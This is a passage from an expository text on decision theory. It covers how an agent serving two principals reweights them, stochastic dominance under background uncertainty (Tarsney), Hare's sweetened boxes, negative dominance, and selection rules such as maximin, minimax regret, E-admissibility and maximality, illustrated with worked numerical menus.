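Here w₁ and w₂ are the initial weights, P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities the principals gave to the robot's observations, given its past actions, and E₁ and E₂ are the utilities they would now expect from the action. If the weights start equal and the principals gave the observation probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, the weights become 0.8 and 0.2 after rescaling to add up to 1. The principal who gave the observation the higher probability gains influence. In the cake example, equal weights become 0.9 and 0.1 when the cake is red, and giving Alice the whole cake yields 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. If Alice and Bob had been only 60 per cent sure of their colours, giving Alice the whole cake would have yielded 18, so the robot would have split it.

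The proof applies the supporting-hyperplane argument to whole policies, which requires that the agent be able to mix them. In *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, Critch (2017) allows this by having the agent draw a random number, or seed, at the start and use it once to choose which policy to follow from then on. The reweighting has the same algebra as Bayesian updating on whose picture of the world is right. Critch warns that it means something different, because the weights express how much each person's interests count, and the agent need not believe anything about who is right.

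The theorem also assumes that the principals know each other's beliefs and still disagree. The advantage of the bet comes entirely from that disagreement. An outsider who thought both colours equally likely would expect each person to get 15 from the bet and 20 from sharing, and would advise them to share. If the cake turns out to be red, Bob gets nothing and has a reason to ask for new terms. Critch and Russell accept that such an arrangement depends on the principals being willing to uphold it after the robot has settled the bet.

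### From fitting weights to holding them

Someone who saw only that the robot gave Alice a whole cake, and who assumed fixed weights, would conclude that her utility counted for more than twice as much as Bob's. But the weights could have started equal. Even someone who knew the complete policy could conclude only that Alice's initial weight was between about 0.18 and 0.82.

On the four-option menu, too, a choice is compatible with a range of weights. An agent that takes A+ might count a point on the first objective for slightly less than a point on the second, or might not care about the second at all. The weight at which A+ and B tie, 0.458, also depends on the units, because a weight shows how much an objective matters only relative to the scale on which the agent measures it. Doubling every score on the first objective would leave the options themselves unchanged but lower the tie weight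 to about 0.297.

An agent that has adopted weights is also committed to choices on other menus. With w = 0.6, it must choose A over B and A+ over B. Dominance permits either option from each menu. An agent that follows only dominance could therefore choose A from a menu of A and B, which fits weights of 0.5 or more, and B from a menu of A+ and B, which fits weights of 0.458 or less. No single weight fits both choices, so this agent can't have been applying one fixed weighting.

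Even a choice that fits exactly one weight can come from a rule other than maximising a weighted sum. Suppose an agent maximises the lower of its two expected scores. Among all the lotteries between A+ and B, it will choose the fair coin, whose lower score is 5.25. The coin maximises the weighted sum only at w = 0.458, but the agent never used that weight. Che and colleagues prove more generally that every Pareto optimum in a closed convex set also maximises a function that takes the smallest of one or more weighted sums, so the choice alone doesn't reveal which function the agent used.

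Wald used Bayes solutions as a mathematical tool without endorsing the priors behind them. Owhadi and Scovel (2015), in *Towards Machine Wald*, quote the statistician Jacob Wolfowitz, who thought that one of Wald's most important papers had gone almost unnoticed partly because its use of Bayes solutions put readers off. Wolfowitz explained that Wald had not really emphasised that he was using them "only as a tool". Because nothing outside the class of Bayes procedures does better, a statistician can search within it without believing any of the priors.

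The argument also depends on convexity, and an agent that takes C when no lotteries are available has made a choice that fits no weights. An AI model that maximised a weighted sum would never choose C, whatever weights its user supplied. Some menus are convex even without lotteries. Money and time can often be divided, and when the loss is convex, as squared error is, Duanmu and Roy show that averaging several guesses is at least as good in every state as picking one of them at random. Ashraf, however, can't save half of Nineveh and half of the thousand people. He could still toss a coin, but he might think it wrong to decide between a city and a thousand lives by chance. He might also deny that higher expected scores make a lottery better, because neither A+ nor B is better than C, and so, by the principle of negative dominance, a coin toss between them can't be better than C either.

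These objections show that someone can take an admissible option without adopting weights, but the choice still involves a tradeoff. The official who takes A+ can truthfully deny having had any weights in mind, but someone whose weight on the first objective is below 0.458 can still object that B would have been better.

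## Dominance when outcomes are uncertain

An agent that doesn't know what its options will lead to can compare them state by state, by their chances of reaching each level of payoff, or by their expected totals under each weighting. Each comparison gives its own criterion for dominance. One option can dominate another by one criterion but not by a different one, so the advice to avoid dominated options is ambiguous under uncertainty.

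### Statewise and stochastic dominance

One option statewise dominates another if it pays at least as much in every possible state and more in at least one. First-order stochastic dominance ignores which state brings which payoff. Option x stochastically dominates option y if, for every payoff t,

Pr(x pays at least t) ≥ Pr(y pays at least t),

and the inequality is strict for some t.

*Exceeding Expectations* (Tarsney 2020) illustrates the difference between statewise and stochastic dominance with two tickets on a fair coin. The Heads ticket pays $1 if the coin lands heads, and the Tails ticket pays $2 if it lands tails. Neither statewise dominates the other, because each pays more in one state. But both offer a half chance of at least $1, and only the Tails ticket offers any chance of $2, so the Tails ticket stochastically dominates the Heads ticket.

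Statewise dominance implies stochastic dominance, but the reverse holds only after rearranging equally likely states. For example, if the Heads ticket paid its dollar on tails instead, the Tails ticket would dominate it statewise. An agent that cares only about payoffs and their probabilities has no reason to mind the rearrangement. If an agent does mind, perhaps because it would enjoy winning on heads, the payoffs should have included that enjoyment.

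Stochastic dominance is another unanimity rule. One option stochastically dominates another when its expected utility is at least as high under every increasing utility function and higher under at least one. According to *Background risk and small-stakes risk aversion* (2020), an expected-utility maximiser respects stochastic dominance exactly when its utility function is increasing. Increasing functions range from extremely risk-averse to risk-seeking, so stochastic dominance alone barely constrains how much risk to take. Suppose an agent cares only about saving lives and values each life equally. It can save 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 or 10 lives with probability 0.51. Neither option stochastically dominates the other, so the agent may choose the second, even though the first saves about a hundred times as many lives on average.

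Decision theorists rarely dispute that an agent should reject stochastically dominated options. Tarsney makes the much stronger claim that this is all rationality requires, so that an option is permissible if and only if nothing on the menu stochastically dominates it. This is maximality, with one option preferred to another exactly when it stochastically dominates it. He knows of only one earlier advocate, Charles Manski. He accepts that the theory looks far too permissive, but argues that it becomes much stricter once the agent accounts for everything else it is uncertain about.

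### How background uncertainty creates dominance

Suppose an agent must choose between a sure gain of 1 and a gamble that yields 3 or 0 with equal probability. The numbers measure how good the outcomes are and, unlike von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities, imply no attitude to risk. The gamble has the higher expectation, 1.5, but neither option stochastically dominates the other, because the sure gain is more likely to yield at least 1 and the gamble is more likely to yield at least 3.

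Now suppose the agent cares about a total that includes this payoff and a random background amount Z, which doesn't depend on its choice. Let Z have a Laplace distribution centred on zero, so that its density falls exponentially on both sides of zero, in proportion to e^(−|z|/ρ). The scale ρ measures how widely Z is spread. The table shows the chance, in per cent, that the agent's total reaches various targets.

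| Target | Sure gain, scale 10 | Gamble, scale 10 | Sure gain, scale 1 | Gamble, scale 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 99.9 | 99.8 |
| 0 | 54.8 | 56.5 | 81.6 | 73.8 |
| 1 | 50.0 | 52.2 | 50.0 | 55.8 |
| 3 | 40.9 | 43.5 | 6.8 | 26.2 |

At scale 10, the gamble has a better chance of reaching every target, including those not in the table, so it stochastically dominates the sure gain. At scale 1 it doesn't, because the sure gain is more likely to bring the total to at least 0.

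To see why, take any target t. When the gamble pays 3, it reaches t in some cases where a gain of 1 would have fallen short, namely when Z is between t − 3 and t − 1. When it pays nothing, it misses t in some cases where a gain of 1 would have been enough, namely when Z is between t − 1 and t. The two results of the gamble are equally likely, so the gamble has the better chance of reaching t when

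P(t − 3 ≤ Z < t − 1) > P(t − 1 ≤ Z < t).

The first interval is twice as long as the second, so the gamble wins unless the noise is, on average, at least twice as dense over the second. At scale 10 the density changes by a factor of at most e^0.3, about 1.35, over a distance of 3, so this never happens. At scale 1 it can change by a factor of about 20, and for a target of 0 the first interval has a probability of 15.9 per cent and the second 31.6 per cent. The gamble becomes dominant once the scale passes about 2.1.

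Tarsney proves a general version called the Sufficiency Theorem. It uses a plot of each option's chance of reaching each target before any noise is added. The area where the first option's curve is higher is its upside, and the area where it is lower is its downside. The upside minus the downside equals the difference in expectation. The first option dominates whenever the ratio of upside to downside exceeds the largest factor by which the noise density changes over a distance equal to the range of payoffs. The gamble has an upside of 0.5 × 2 = 1 and a downside of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, so the ratio is 2, which exceeds the factor of 1.35. The test is sufficient but not necessary. In this example, it requires a noise scale above 4.3, although dominance begins at 2.1.

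Stretching the noise brings that factor down towards 1, so an option with a higher expectation will dominate its rival if the noise is wide enough and has the right shape. *Stochastic Dominance Under Independent Noise* (2018) independently reached the related result that, for any finite set of gambles with different expectations, some background risk makes every agent that respects stochastic dominance rank them by expectation. Independent noise never removes an existing dominance relation or makes an option with a lower expectation dominant.

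Even modest background uncertainty can tightly constrain which options are permissible. In one of Tarsney's examples, an agent can do nothing or perform an act that causes one death with probability 0.5 and saves two lives with probability p. The act has the higher expectation when p is above 0.25. If the agent's uncertainty about the background total follows a Laplace distribution, and the agent is 95 per cent sure that the total lies within 500 lives of zero, the act stochastically dominates doing nothing when p is above about 0.2523. An agent that only avoids stochastically dominated options must then behave almost exactly like one that maximises expected lives saved.

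An option with the higher expectation may not dominate when that expectation depends on a tiny chance of an enormous payoff. If the act might save 2,000 lives instead of two, it has the higher expectation when p is above 0.00025 but dominates only when p is above about 0.0030, twelve times as much. A second theorem implies that below some probability, no prize is large enough to make a long shot dominate a sure gain. Tarsney estimates this threshold as the sure gain divided by the interquartile range of the noise, the width of its middle half. For a sure gain of 10 lives and a range of a billion, the threshold is about one in a hundred million. An agent may therefore refuse Pascal's Mugging, in which a stranger demands the agent's wallet and promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it has a higher expected value than the wallet.

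Stochastic dominance can also rank options when expectations can't. In the St Petersburg game, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. The prize is 2 if the first toss lands heads and doubles with every further toss needed, so the game has an infinite expectation. Adding 1 to every prize leaves the expectation infinite, but the improved game stochastically dominates the original.

### The conditions on the noise

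Tarsney's argument for dominance as a general decision theory relies on four conditions:

- the background amount is independent of the choice and of the chosen option's own payoff;
- the background amount and the payoff add up to the total the agent cares about;
- the noise has large tails, meaning that there is a limit to how fast its density can change in proportion to its size;
- the noise is widely spread compared with the payoffs at stake.

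The third condition excludes the normal distribution. Far enough out in its left tail, the density rises by more than any given factor over a distance of 3, so normal noise, however wide, would never make the gamble dominate the sure gain. Noise with a lower limit would also fail. If the background total could not fall below −1,000, the sure gain would guarantee a total of at least −999, and the gamble would not.

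Tarsney argues that agents who care about the total value in the universe meet the last two conditions. They don't know how large the universe is, how many creatures live in it or whether those creatures' lives are good on average. He estimates that the interquartile range of this uncertainty is at least the value of about a billion human lives. He points out that an agent unsure which of several distributions is correct should average them, and that the average has tails as heavy as the heaviest among them. The case is weaker for someone who cares only about their own village. Tarsney thinks even this person should put no firm limit on how well or badly the village might fare, because only impossibilities should get zero probability, but he admits that this principle is controversial.

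It seems odd that someone deciding on a risky rescue should have to consider the welfare of beings in distant galaxies whom the rescue can't affect. Tarsney replies with the example of Methuselah, the only sentient being there will ever be, who makes a single choice. He can have 100 years of happy life for certain, or 1,500 years with probability 0.1 and none otherwise. Tarsney thinks either choice is reasonable. He then adds a box that will give Methuselah a random number of further years, happy if the number is positive and unhappy if it is negative, drawn from a Laplace distribution with a scale of 10,000. The certain option no longer guarantees 100 happy years, and the gamble gives Methuselah a better chance of reaching every possible total, so Tarsney thinks refusing the gamble would now be irrational.

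The reply is convincing for Methuselah because he will live through the total. Someone deciding on a rescue may deny that the lives saved and the welfare of distant beings belong in one sum. Or they may care about the difference their act makes. In that case, they compare a gain of 1 with an even chance of 3 or nothing, and have no noise to add. Tarsney's premises do not rule out either attitude. They show only that agents who care about a large and uncertain total can't combine extreme caution with respect for stochastic dominance.

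Another worry is that the theory demands too much, since it can require an agent to accept gambles with a one-in-a-billion chance of success. Tarsney accepts this and would treat any such requirement as a discovery, because he thinks the case for rejecting dominated options is stronger than our intuitions about tiny probabilities.

The theorem also needs a single ordered scale of value. Stochastic dominance itself only requires payoffs to be ranked, which helps in ethics, where it can be unclear how to calculate expectations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* asks, for example, how someone who thinks it is always wrong to kill an innocent person should evaluate an act with a minuscule risk of doing so. If two acts are otherwise alike, the one with the smaller risk dominates, whatever number we assign to the killing. But the argument from background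 noise adds payoffs together, and an agent with incomparable objectives can't add them into a single total.

Suppose the agent choosing between A+ = (8.5, 2.5) and B = (2, 8) expects independent noise on both scores. However wide the noise is, A+ still has a better chance of reaching a high target on the first objective, and B on the second. Noise can make one option dominate another only if the dominant option's expected score is already at least as high on each objective. Background uncertainty can therefore determine how much risk to take with one kind of good, but not how much of one good to give up for another.

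### Hare's two boxes

When some outcomes are incomparable, stochastic dominance can conflict with a natural way of reasoning about states. The best-known example is from *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010), which describes preferences that are "insensitive to mild sweetening". As in the small-improvement test, a person has no preference between two prizes, A and B, and still has none when either one is improved slightly, to A+ or B+. Hare says this attitude can naturally be described as "tortured ambivalence". The conflict arises when the person doesn't know which prize is where.

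Suppose two prizes, A and B, score (8, 2) and (2, 8) on two objectives. A fair coin decides which prize goes into which of two closed boxes. Box 1 also contains a sweetener worth half a point on each objective.

| | Heads | Tails | Expected scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box 1 | A+ = (8.5, 2.5) | B+ = (2.5, 8.5) | (5.5, 5.5) |
| Box 2 | B = (2, 8) | A = (8, 2) | (5, 5) |

The choice is between A+ and B if the coin landed heads, and between B+ and A if it landed tails. In each case, the agent prefers neither option. Yet at every weighting, Box 1 has an expected total of 5.5 and Box 2 has an expected total of 5.

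Hare calls the view that favours Box 1 prospectism because it is based on each option's prospects, meaning its chances of yielding each prize. Under deferentialism, the agent should defer to the preferences it would have if it knew all the facts, so it may choose either box. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, explains both views with a rescue case. You would have no preference between saving one particular person in three hours and another in two and a half, but you don't know who is at the end of which route. The deferentialist points out that you would still have no preference if you knew. Hare answers that you have some reason to take the shorter route and none to take the longer one. He calls the choice between the two views "a difficult, open problem" but favours prospectism.

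If you know that you would prefer Box 1 however the coin landed, you should prefer it now. The deferentialist reasons similarly about an agent that knows only that it would lack a preference, but a missing preference may not carry over in the same way. If the agent learned that the coin had landed heads, it would have to weigh a loss on the second objective against a gain on the first. Before learning this, it has no such loss to weigh, because each box is equally likely to contain either kind of prize.

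A third box makes the conflict sharper. Let Box 3 contain A on heads and B on tails, with no sweetener.

1. Box 1 is better than Box 3 in both states, so the agent prefers Box 1 to Box 3.
2. Boxes 2 and 3 each give a half chance of A and a half chance of B. If only the chances matter, they are equally good.
3. By transitivity, the agent prefers Box 1 to Box 2.

Anyone who permits Box 2 and keeps transitivity must reject the second step. They have to say that two boxes with the same chances of the same prizes are not equally good, simply because the coin assigns the prizes differently.

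Tarsney reports that Miriam Schoenfield and, separately, Adam Bales, Daniel Cohen and Toby Handfield took the permissive side in 2014, holding that rationality doesn't require an agent to prefer an option that is not better in any possible state. Tarsney objects that this conclusion depends on how one groups possible histories into states. In the four possible histories, the agent takes Box 1 and gets A+ or B+, or takes Box 2 and gets A or B. If we group the history with A+ together with the one with A, and B+ with B, Box 1 is better in both groups. But the original grouping isn't arbitrary if the coin has already landed, because an agent who takes Box 1 and finds A+ would have found B, not A, in Box 2. The disagreement is therefore about whether a choice should depend on what the agent would have got from the other box or only on the chances of each prize.

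Ralf Bader (2018) uses stochastic dominance to defend choosing Box 1. Each box gives a half chance of an A-type prize and a half chance of a B-type prize, and Box 1's prizes are the sweetened ones. His argument supports the prospectist's verdict on Hare's boxes, but not prospectism in general. We can see the difference by adding a third state, as likely as heads or tails, in which Box 1 contains (4, 4) and Box 2 contains (4.1, 4.1). Box 1 now has expected scores of (5, 5) and Box 2 has (4.7, 4.7), so every weighting still favours Box 1. But Box 1 isn't better in any state, and it is worse in the third. Stochastic dominance no longer favours either box, since only Box 2 gives any chance of scoring at least 4.1 on both objectives and only Box 1 gives any chance of A+. Ryan Doody has objected that prospectism can require an option that is never better and might be worse. Peterson (2015) discusses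 a different objection, about sequences of trades that leave the agent worse off, in *Prospectism and the weak money pump argument*.

### Negative dominance

An agent that follows the unanimity rule can also prefer a lottery to a sure thing even when it prefers none of the lottery's outcomes to that sure thing. Lederman (2023), in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance*, proposes a principle called negative dominance that forbids this. Under this principle, an agent may strictly prefer lottery f to lottery g only if it strictly prefers some possible outcome of f to some possible outcome of g.

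Hare's boxes satisfy the principle, because A+ in Box 1 is better than A in Box 2. The fair coin between A+ and B does not satisfy it when the alternative is C = (4, 4). Neither A+ nor B is better than C, but the coin is better than C under the unanimity rule because its expected scores are (5.25, 5.25).

Lederman illustrates the principle with a shopper who wants more apples and more oranges but has no settled rate of exchange between them. Gaining four apples for two oranges, written (4, −2), is neither better nor worse for the shopper than making no trade. The same is true of giving up two apples for four oranges, written (−2, 4). A coin toss between these trades has an average gain of one apple and one orange, which the shopper would gladly accept if it were certain. But the shopper will end up with one of the two trades, and doesn't prefer either to making no trade.

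When preferences are complete, negative dominance is hard to deny. If no outcome of f is better than any outcome of g, then every outcome of g is at least as good as every outcome of f, so it would be absurd to prefer f. This inference fails when preferences are incomplete, because "not better" no longer implies "at most as good". Negative dominance then needs a separate justification, and it conflicts with independence, under which improving one part of a lottery improves the whole. Suppose the shopper is risk-neutral when only one kind of fruit is involved.

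1. An even chance of gaining or losing four apples is as good as no change. So is an even chance of gaining or losing four oranges.
2. By independence, a coin toss between these two gambles is also as good as no change. It gives (4, 0), (−4, 0), (0, 4) and (0, −4) a quarter chance each.
3. Improve (−4, 0) to (−4, 4) and (0, −4) to (4, −4). By independence again, the new lottery is better than no change.
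4. Group its four outcomes differently. An even chance of (0, 4) or (−4, 4) varies only in apples and is as good as (−2, 4). An even chance of (4, 0) or (4, −4) varies only in oranges and is as good as (4, −2).
5. So an even chance of (−2, 4) or (4, −2) is better than no change, although neither outcome is.

The proof assumes that the shopper values a lottery at its average if the lottery varies in a single fruit, but it doesn't assume this for other lotteries. Lederman shows that the conflict remains even if the shopper is risk-averse about each fruit, or accepts some rates of exchange between fruits, as long as suitable trades in both directions stay incomparable with the status quo.

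Lederman gives up independence, one of the four conditions behind the theorem that represents incomplete preferences by a set of utility functions. He thinks averaging discards information the agent may care about. An even chance of (4, 4) or (−2, −2) has the same average as the shopper's coin toss, but one of its outcomes is a clear improvement. He proves that a theory with negative dominance and a weaker form of independence is consistent, and that negative dominance is compatible with stochastic dominance. An agent can therefore take Box 1 in Hare's case and still decline to rank the coin toss above C.

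A stronger principle, from Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti (2008), rules out this combination. It holds that if f₁ is incomparable with g₁, and f₂ with g₂, then mixing f₁ with f₂ and g₁ with g₂ in the same proportions yields incomparable lotteries. Since A+ is incomparable with B, and B+ with A, the two boxes would be incomparable despite the stochastic dominance. Negative dominance avoids this result because it compares every possible outcome of one lottery with every possible outcome of the other.

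*Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) shows that, given plausible background assumptions, if some values are incomparable, a weak form of negative dominance conflicts with a weak form of ex ante Pareto. Ex ante Pareto says that a lottery is better if it gives some people unambiguously better prospects and everyone else equally good ones. To see the conflict in the example menu, let the two scores be the utilities of two people. The coin between A+ and B gives each of them an expected utility of 5.25, while C gives each of them 4 for certain, so both would choose the coin, and ex ante Pareto implies that it is better than C. But if A+ and B are each incomparable with C, negative dominance implies that the coin is not better. The paper concludes that this conflict counts against incomparability. Someone more confident that values can be incomparable could instead reject one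 of the two principles, and someone who already doubts that averages settle such choices has some reason to reject ex ante Pareto.

Background uncertainty also affects the choice between the coin and C. Suppose each score includes independent Laplace noise of scale 20, whichever option the agent takes. For every pair of targets, the coin then has a better chance than C of meeting both. With a target of 4 on each objective, for example, the chance is 27.3 per cent for the coin and 25 per cent for C. The coin now stochastically dominates C, and negative dominance permits preferring it because some of the coin's possible totals are better than some of C's. An agent that respects stochastic dominance can then defend taking C only by leaving the noise out, for instance because it cares about the difference its choice makes, not the totals.

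## Rules for selecting among admissible options

Once A is ruled out, an agent can choose among A+ = (8.5, 2.5), B = (2, 8) and C = (4, 4) by applying a selection rule, a further criterion that narrows the set of admissible options. Decision theorists have proposed many such rules, and each of the three options is selected by at least one well-known rule, so the agent still has to decide which rule to use.

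### Five rules on one menu

Five common rules need only the scores.

- E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one weighting in a given set. Here the set contains every weight from 0 to 1.
- Maximin selects the option whose lower score is highest.
- Minimax regret measures how far each option falls short of the best available score on each objective. The larger shortfall is the option's regret, and the rule selects the option with the smallest regret.
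- Equal weights selects the option with the highest average score.
- Priority to the second objective selects the option with the highest score on that objective, and uses the first objective only to break ties.

| Option | Scores | Lower score | Shortfalls | Regret | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A+ | (8.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | (0, 5.5) | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| B | (2, 8) | 2 | (6.5, 0) | 6.5 | 5 |
| C | (4, 4) | 4 | (4.5, 4) | 4.5 | 4 |

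E-admissibility still keeps A+ and B. Maximin and minimax regret both select C, which has a maximum regret of 4.5. Equal weighting selects A+, and giving priority to the second objective selects B.

Maximin ranks options only by their lower score. In *How to Choose Among Choice Functions*, the philosopher Bradley also considers a milder rule, modelled on one by the economist Leonid Hurwicz, that values each option at a weighted average of its worst and best results. Applied to the scores, this rule selects C only if the lower score has a weight of more than three quarters, and A+ if it has less.

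An option's regret depends on which other options are available. If B were unavailable, C would still fall 4.5 short of A+ on the first objective, but A+ would fall only 1.5 short of C on the second. Minimax regret would then select A+ instead of C.

### Changing the units

Now suppose the agent multiplies every score on the second objective by three. The options stay the same, because von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities have no natural unit, just as temperature can be measured in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The scores become A+ = (8.5, 7.5), B = (2, 24) and C = (4, 12).

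| Rule | Original units | Second objective tripled |
|---|---|---|
| E-admissibility, all weights | A+ and B | A+ and B |
| Maximin | C | A+ |
| Minimax regret | C | B |
| Equal weights | A+ | B |
| Priority to the second objective | B | B |

The change has opposite effects on maximin and minimax regret. Larger numbers on the second objective are less likely to be an option's lower score, so maximin now depends mostly on the first objective, where A+ is strongest. Minimax regret depends on the largest gaps, which are now on the second objective, where A+ falls 16.5 short of B and C falls 12 short. Maximin selects B if the multiplier is below 0.5, C if it is between 0.5 and 1.6, and A+ if it is above 1.6, so an agent could make maximin select any of the three options by adjusting the multiplier.

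The zero point is arbitrary too. If the agent added 3 to every original score on the second objective, maximin would select A+, whose lower score would be 5.5. Equal weights and minimax regret would give the same answers as before, since they depend only on differences between scores. To use either of them, the agent has to judge how a one-point gain on the first objective compares with a one-point gain on the second. To use maximin, it has to judge whether a score of 4 on one objective is as good as a score of 4 on the other. By making either judgement, the agent already takes a position on the tradeoff between the objectives.

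Maximin and minimax regret come from the study of choice under uncertainty, where payoffs in different states share a scale. Troffaes (2018), in *Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities*, assumes that the agent measures its gains on one utility scale for every state of the world. A payoff of 8 if it rains is then better than a payoff of 2 if it stays dry, and an extra point is worth the same in either state. Objectives such as pay and free time have no shared scale.

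An obvious remedy is to standardise the scores, so that the lowest score on the menu for each objective becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. On the menu of A+, B and C, A+ then scores (1, 0) and B scores (0, 1), so they tie under equal weights. But if the dominated option A = (8, 2) is still on the menu, the lowest score on the second objective is 2 instead of 2.5. A+ then gets 0.08 on that objective and beats B, so an option that the agent should never take has broken the tie. The agent could instead standardise against a fixed range for each objective, such as the range from the worst job it can imagine to the best, but it would need a reason to treat the two ranges as equally important.

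E-admissibility passes the rescaling test when the agent allows every weight, because each weighting in the old units corresponds to one in the new units. An agent that allows a narrower range has to convert it to the new units. Weights from 0.4 to 0.6 become weights from about 0.67 to 0.82 after the tripling, and A+ and B both remain E-admissible. If the agent forgot to convert the range, only B would be E-admissible. Priority to the second objective also passes, since it uses only the order of the scores, but it allows no gain on the first objective to make up for a loss on the second.

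### Extending the agent's values or adding to them

A selection rule extends an agent's values if it draws out something the agent is already committed to. It adds a new value if two agents with the same preferences could reasonably disagree about whether to follow it.

The agent whose weights run from 0.4 to 0.6 already prefers A+ and B to C, so it should remove C before it applies maximin or minimax regret. Both rules then favour A+ over B, because A+ has the higher minimum score (2.5 against 2) and the lower maximum regret (5.5 against 6.5). This ranking depends on a concern for the weakest score, or for missed gains, that is not part of the agent's weights. The agent may well have such a concern, but another agent with the same weights may not.

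Equal weighting is compatible with this agent's preferences, because 0.5 lies within its range and so gives a completion of them. But 0.45 also lies within the range, and at that weight B beats A+ by 5.3 to 5.2, so the agent needs a reason to single out 0.5. It might have one if, for instance, the scores were the utilities of two people entitled to an equal say and it already had a fair way to compare those utilities.

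A rule that gives priority to the second objective selects B, which the agent's preferences permit, but on other menus it would override those preferences. From (8.5, 8) and (0, 8.1), it selects the second option because that option scores 0.1 higher on the second objective, although the first has a much higher weighted score at every weight from 0.4 to 0.6.

E-admissibility uses the same weightings and concerns as maximality, but it also requires that a single weighting support the choice against all its rivals at once. Philosophers disagree about whether rationality requires this.

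### Levi's two stages

Isaac Levi, who proposed E-admissibility in the 1970s, thinks it does, and he defends the requirement in *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities* (1999) with a pair of menus. On the first menu, one gamble wins $55 in state 1 and loses $45 in state 2, a second loses $45 in state 1 and wins $55 in state 2, and a third option is to refuse both and get nothing. The second menu is the same except that the gambles win $45 and lose $55. The agent cares only about expected money and does not rule out any probability for state 1.

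Maximality permits all three options on both menus, because no option beats another at every probability. Refusing is never best on the first menu, since at any probability one of the gambles has an expected gain of at least $5, but it is best on the second whenever the probability of state 1 is between 0.45 and 0.55. Levi objects that maximality misses this difference because it considers only which of two options is better at each probability, not by how much. In his view, an agent that hasn't settled on one probability should still choose something that is best under at least one of the probabilities it takes seriously.

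E-admissibility often leaves several options, so Levi allows a second stage. The agent may, for example, choose the E-admissible option with the greatest security, meaning the highest minimum expected utility. With every weight allowed, the lowest total is 2.5 for A+ and 2 for B, so the agent takes A+. C has a lowest total of 4, but the agent has already dropped it because it isn't E-admissible. As Levi reports, the statistician Peter Walley accepts maximality and lets agents apply the same security criterion to all the options that maximality permits. An agent that did so would take C.

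Levi doesn't require anyone to use security, and he points out that the term could also refer to the worst outcome instead of the lowest expectation. An agent that does use it has already taken all its beliefs into account in the first stage, so it is not being pessimistic about the probabilities. A+ and B also remain incomparable in expected utility, so the agent has not discovered that A+ is better. Levi says that secondary criteria express "a secondary aspect of the goals and values" of the agent. He therefore accepts that the second stage relies on something that the first stage left out, and that agents who agree about the first stage may disagree about the second.

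### Bradley's case for maximality

Bradley tests the rules by comparing what they select from small and large menus. The rules give the following results for A+, B and C when every weight is allowed.

| Rule | Menu of A+ and C | Menu of B and C | Menu of all three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximality | either | either | any |
| E-admissibility | either | either | A+ or B |
| E-admissibility, then security | C | C | A+ |
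| Maximin | C | C | C |
| Minimax regret | A+ | B | C |

Bradley's main objection to E-admissibility is that it violates union consistency, the principle that an option permitted on each of two menus should also be permitted when the menus are combined. E-admissibility permits choosing C over A+ alone and over B alone, but not when all three are available.

Levi's two-stage rule also violates contraction consistency, which requires that an option chosen from a large menu still be acceptable on any smaller menu that contains it. An agent following the rule takes A+ when A+, B and C are all available but switches to C if B is withdrawn. Bradley, who credits the objection to Teddy Seidenfeld, calls the rule "doubly bad". Minimax regret also violates both principles.

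Maximality satisfies both. So does maximin, because it gives each option a fixed value whatever else is on the menu. But maximin treats (4, 4) and (4, 9) as equally good, so an agent that follows it needs to remove dominated options first.

Levi accepts that E-admissibility violates union consistency but denies that this is irrational. C beats A+ only if the weight on the first objective is below 0.25, and it beats B only if the weight is above 0.67. An agent may therefore choose C over either one alone, but no weight makes C beat both. On Levi's view, an agent who chooses an option is committed only to the claim that it is best under some weighting the agent allows. Two such claims about C, based on incompatible weights, do not support choosing it from the larger menu.

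This reply is convincing for an agent that thinks there is a correct weighting but doesn't know what it is. C is not the best option under any weighting, so it is not best under the correct one. The agent can't defend C as a hedge, because if it assigned probabilities to the possible weights, each option's expected total would equal its total at the average weight, and C is not best there either. The reply is weaker against an agent whose incompleteness is assertive, which denies that any weighting is correct. It is harder to see why that agent should have to choose an option that is best under some weighting.

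Allowing lotteries would remove much of the disagreement between maximality and E-admissibility. If the agent could also choose a fair coin flip between A+ and B, maximality would reject C too. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that if the set of probabilities is closed (includes its boundary), then for each option that is not E-admissible, some lottery over E-admissible options beats it. If part of the boundary is missing, the two rules can differ even when the agent can choose any lottery.

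Levi, though, regards menus that contain every lottery as the exception, and Bradley sees no reason to count an unavailable lottery against an available option. Evren describes the corresponding refinement for agents with incomplete tastes, which on a menu without lotteries drops any option, such as C, that a lottery over the others would beat.

Bradley does not claim that maximality is sufficient for rational choice. Suppose you know nothing about how a coin is biased, and you can choose a bet that pays £1 if the next toss lands heads or one that pays £1 if the next ten tosses all do. The first bet dominates the second. But if the second bet also pays a penny whatever happens, it is slightly better when the coin always lands tails, so maximality permits it. Maximin even requires it, because its lowest expected value is a penny and the first bet's is zero. Minimax regret selects the first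 bet, because the expected loss from choosing it is at most a penny, whereas the expected loss from choosing the second can be about 69 pence.

Bradley therefore interprets maximality as rejecting some options without endorsing the rest. He compares this to how a vegetarian rules out every dish that contains meat but doesn't think all the remaining dishes are equally good. He finds a flaw in every stricter rule he considers, and he suspects that no rule for agents with sets of probabilities can endorse everything it permits. But his argument counts against E-admissibility only if rationality requires union consistency, and Levi would say that it does so only for agents with complete preferences.

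### Completing the ranking by caution

An agent could instead use two rankings, an incomplete one for the comparisons it can justify and a complete one for when it has to act. Gilboa, Maccheroni and colleagues (2010), in *Objective and Subjective Rationality in a Multiple Prior Model*, identify conditions under which the complete ranking must be a form of maximin. They call a choice objectively rational if the decision maker can convince others that it is right, and subjectively rational if others cannot convince her that it is wrong. ("Objective" here means provable to others and has nothing to do with objectives such as pay.)

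Both rankings are transitive and continuous, and both rank one option at least as high as another if its result is at least as good in every state. A constant option is one whose result, which may be a lottery with known odds, is the same in every state. The objective ranking compares any two constant options and satisfies independence, but it may leave other pairs unranked. The subjective ranking is complete, and satisfies independence only when the agent mixes both options with a constant one. Two axioms connect the rankings:

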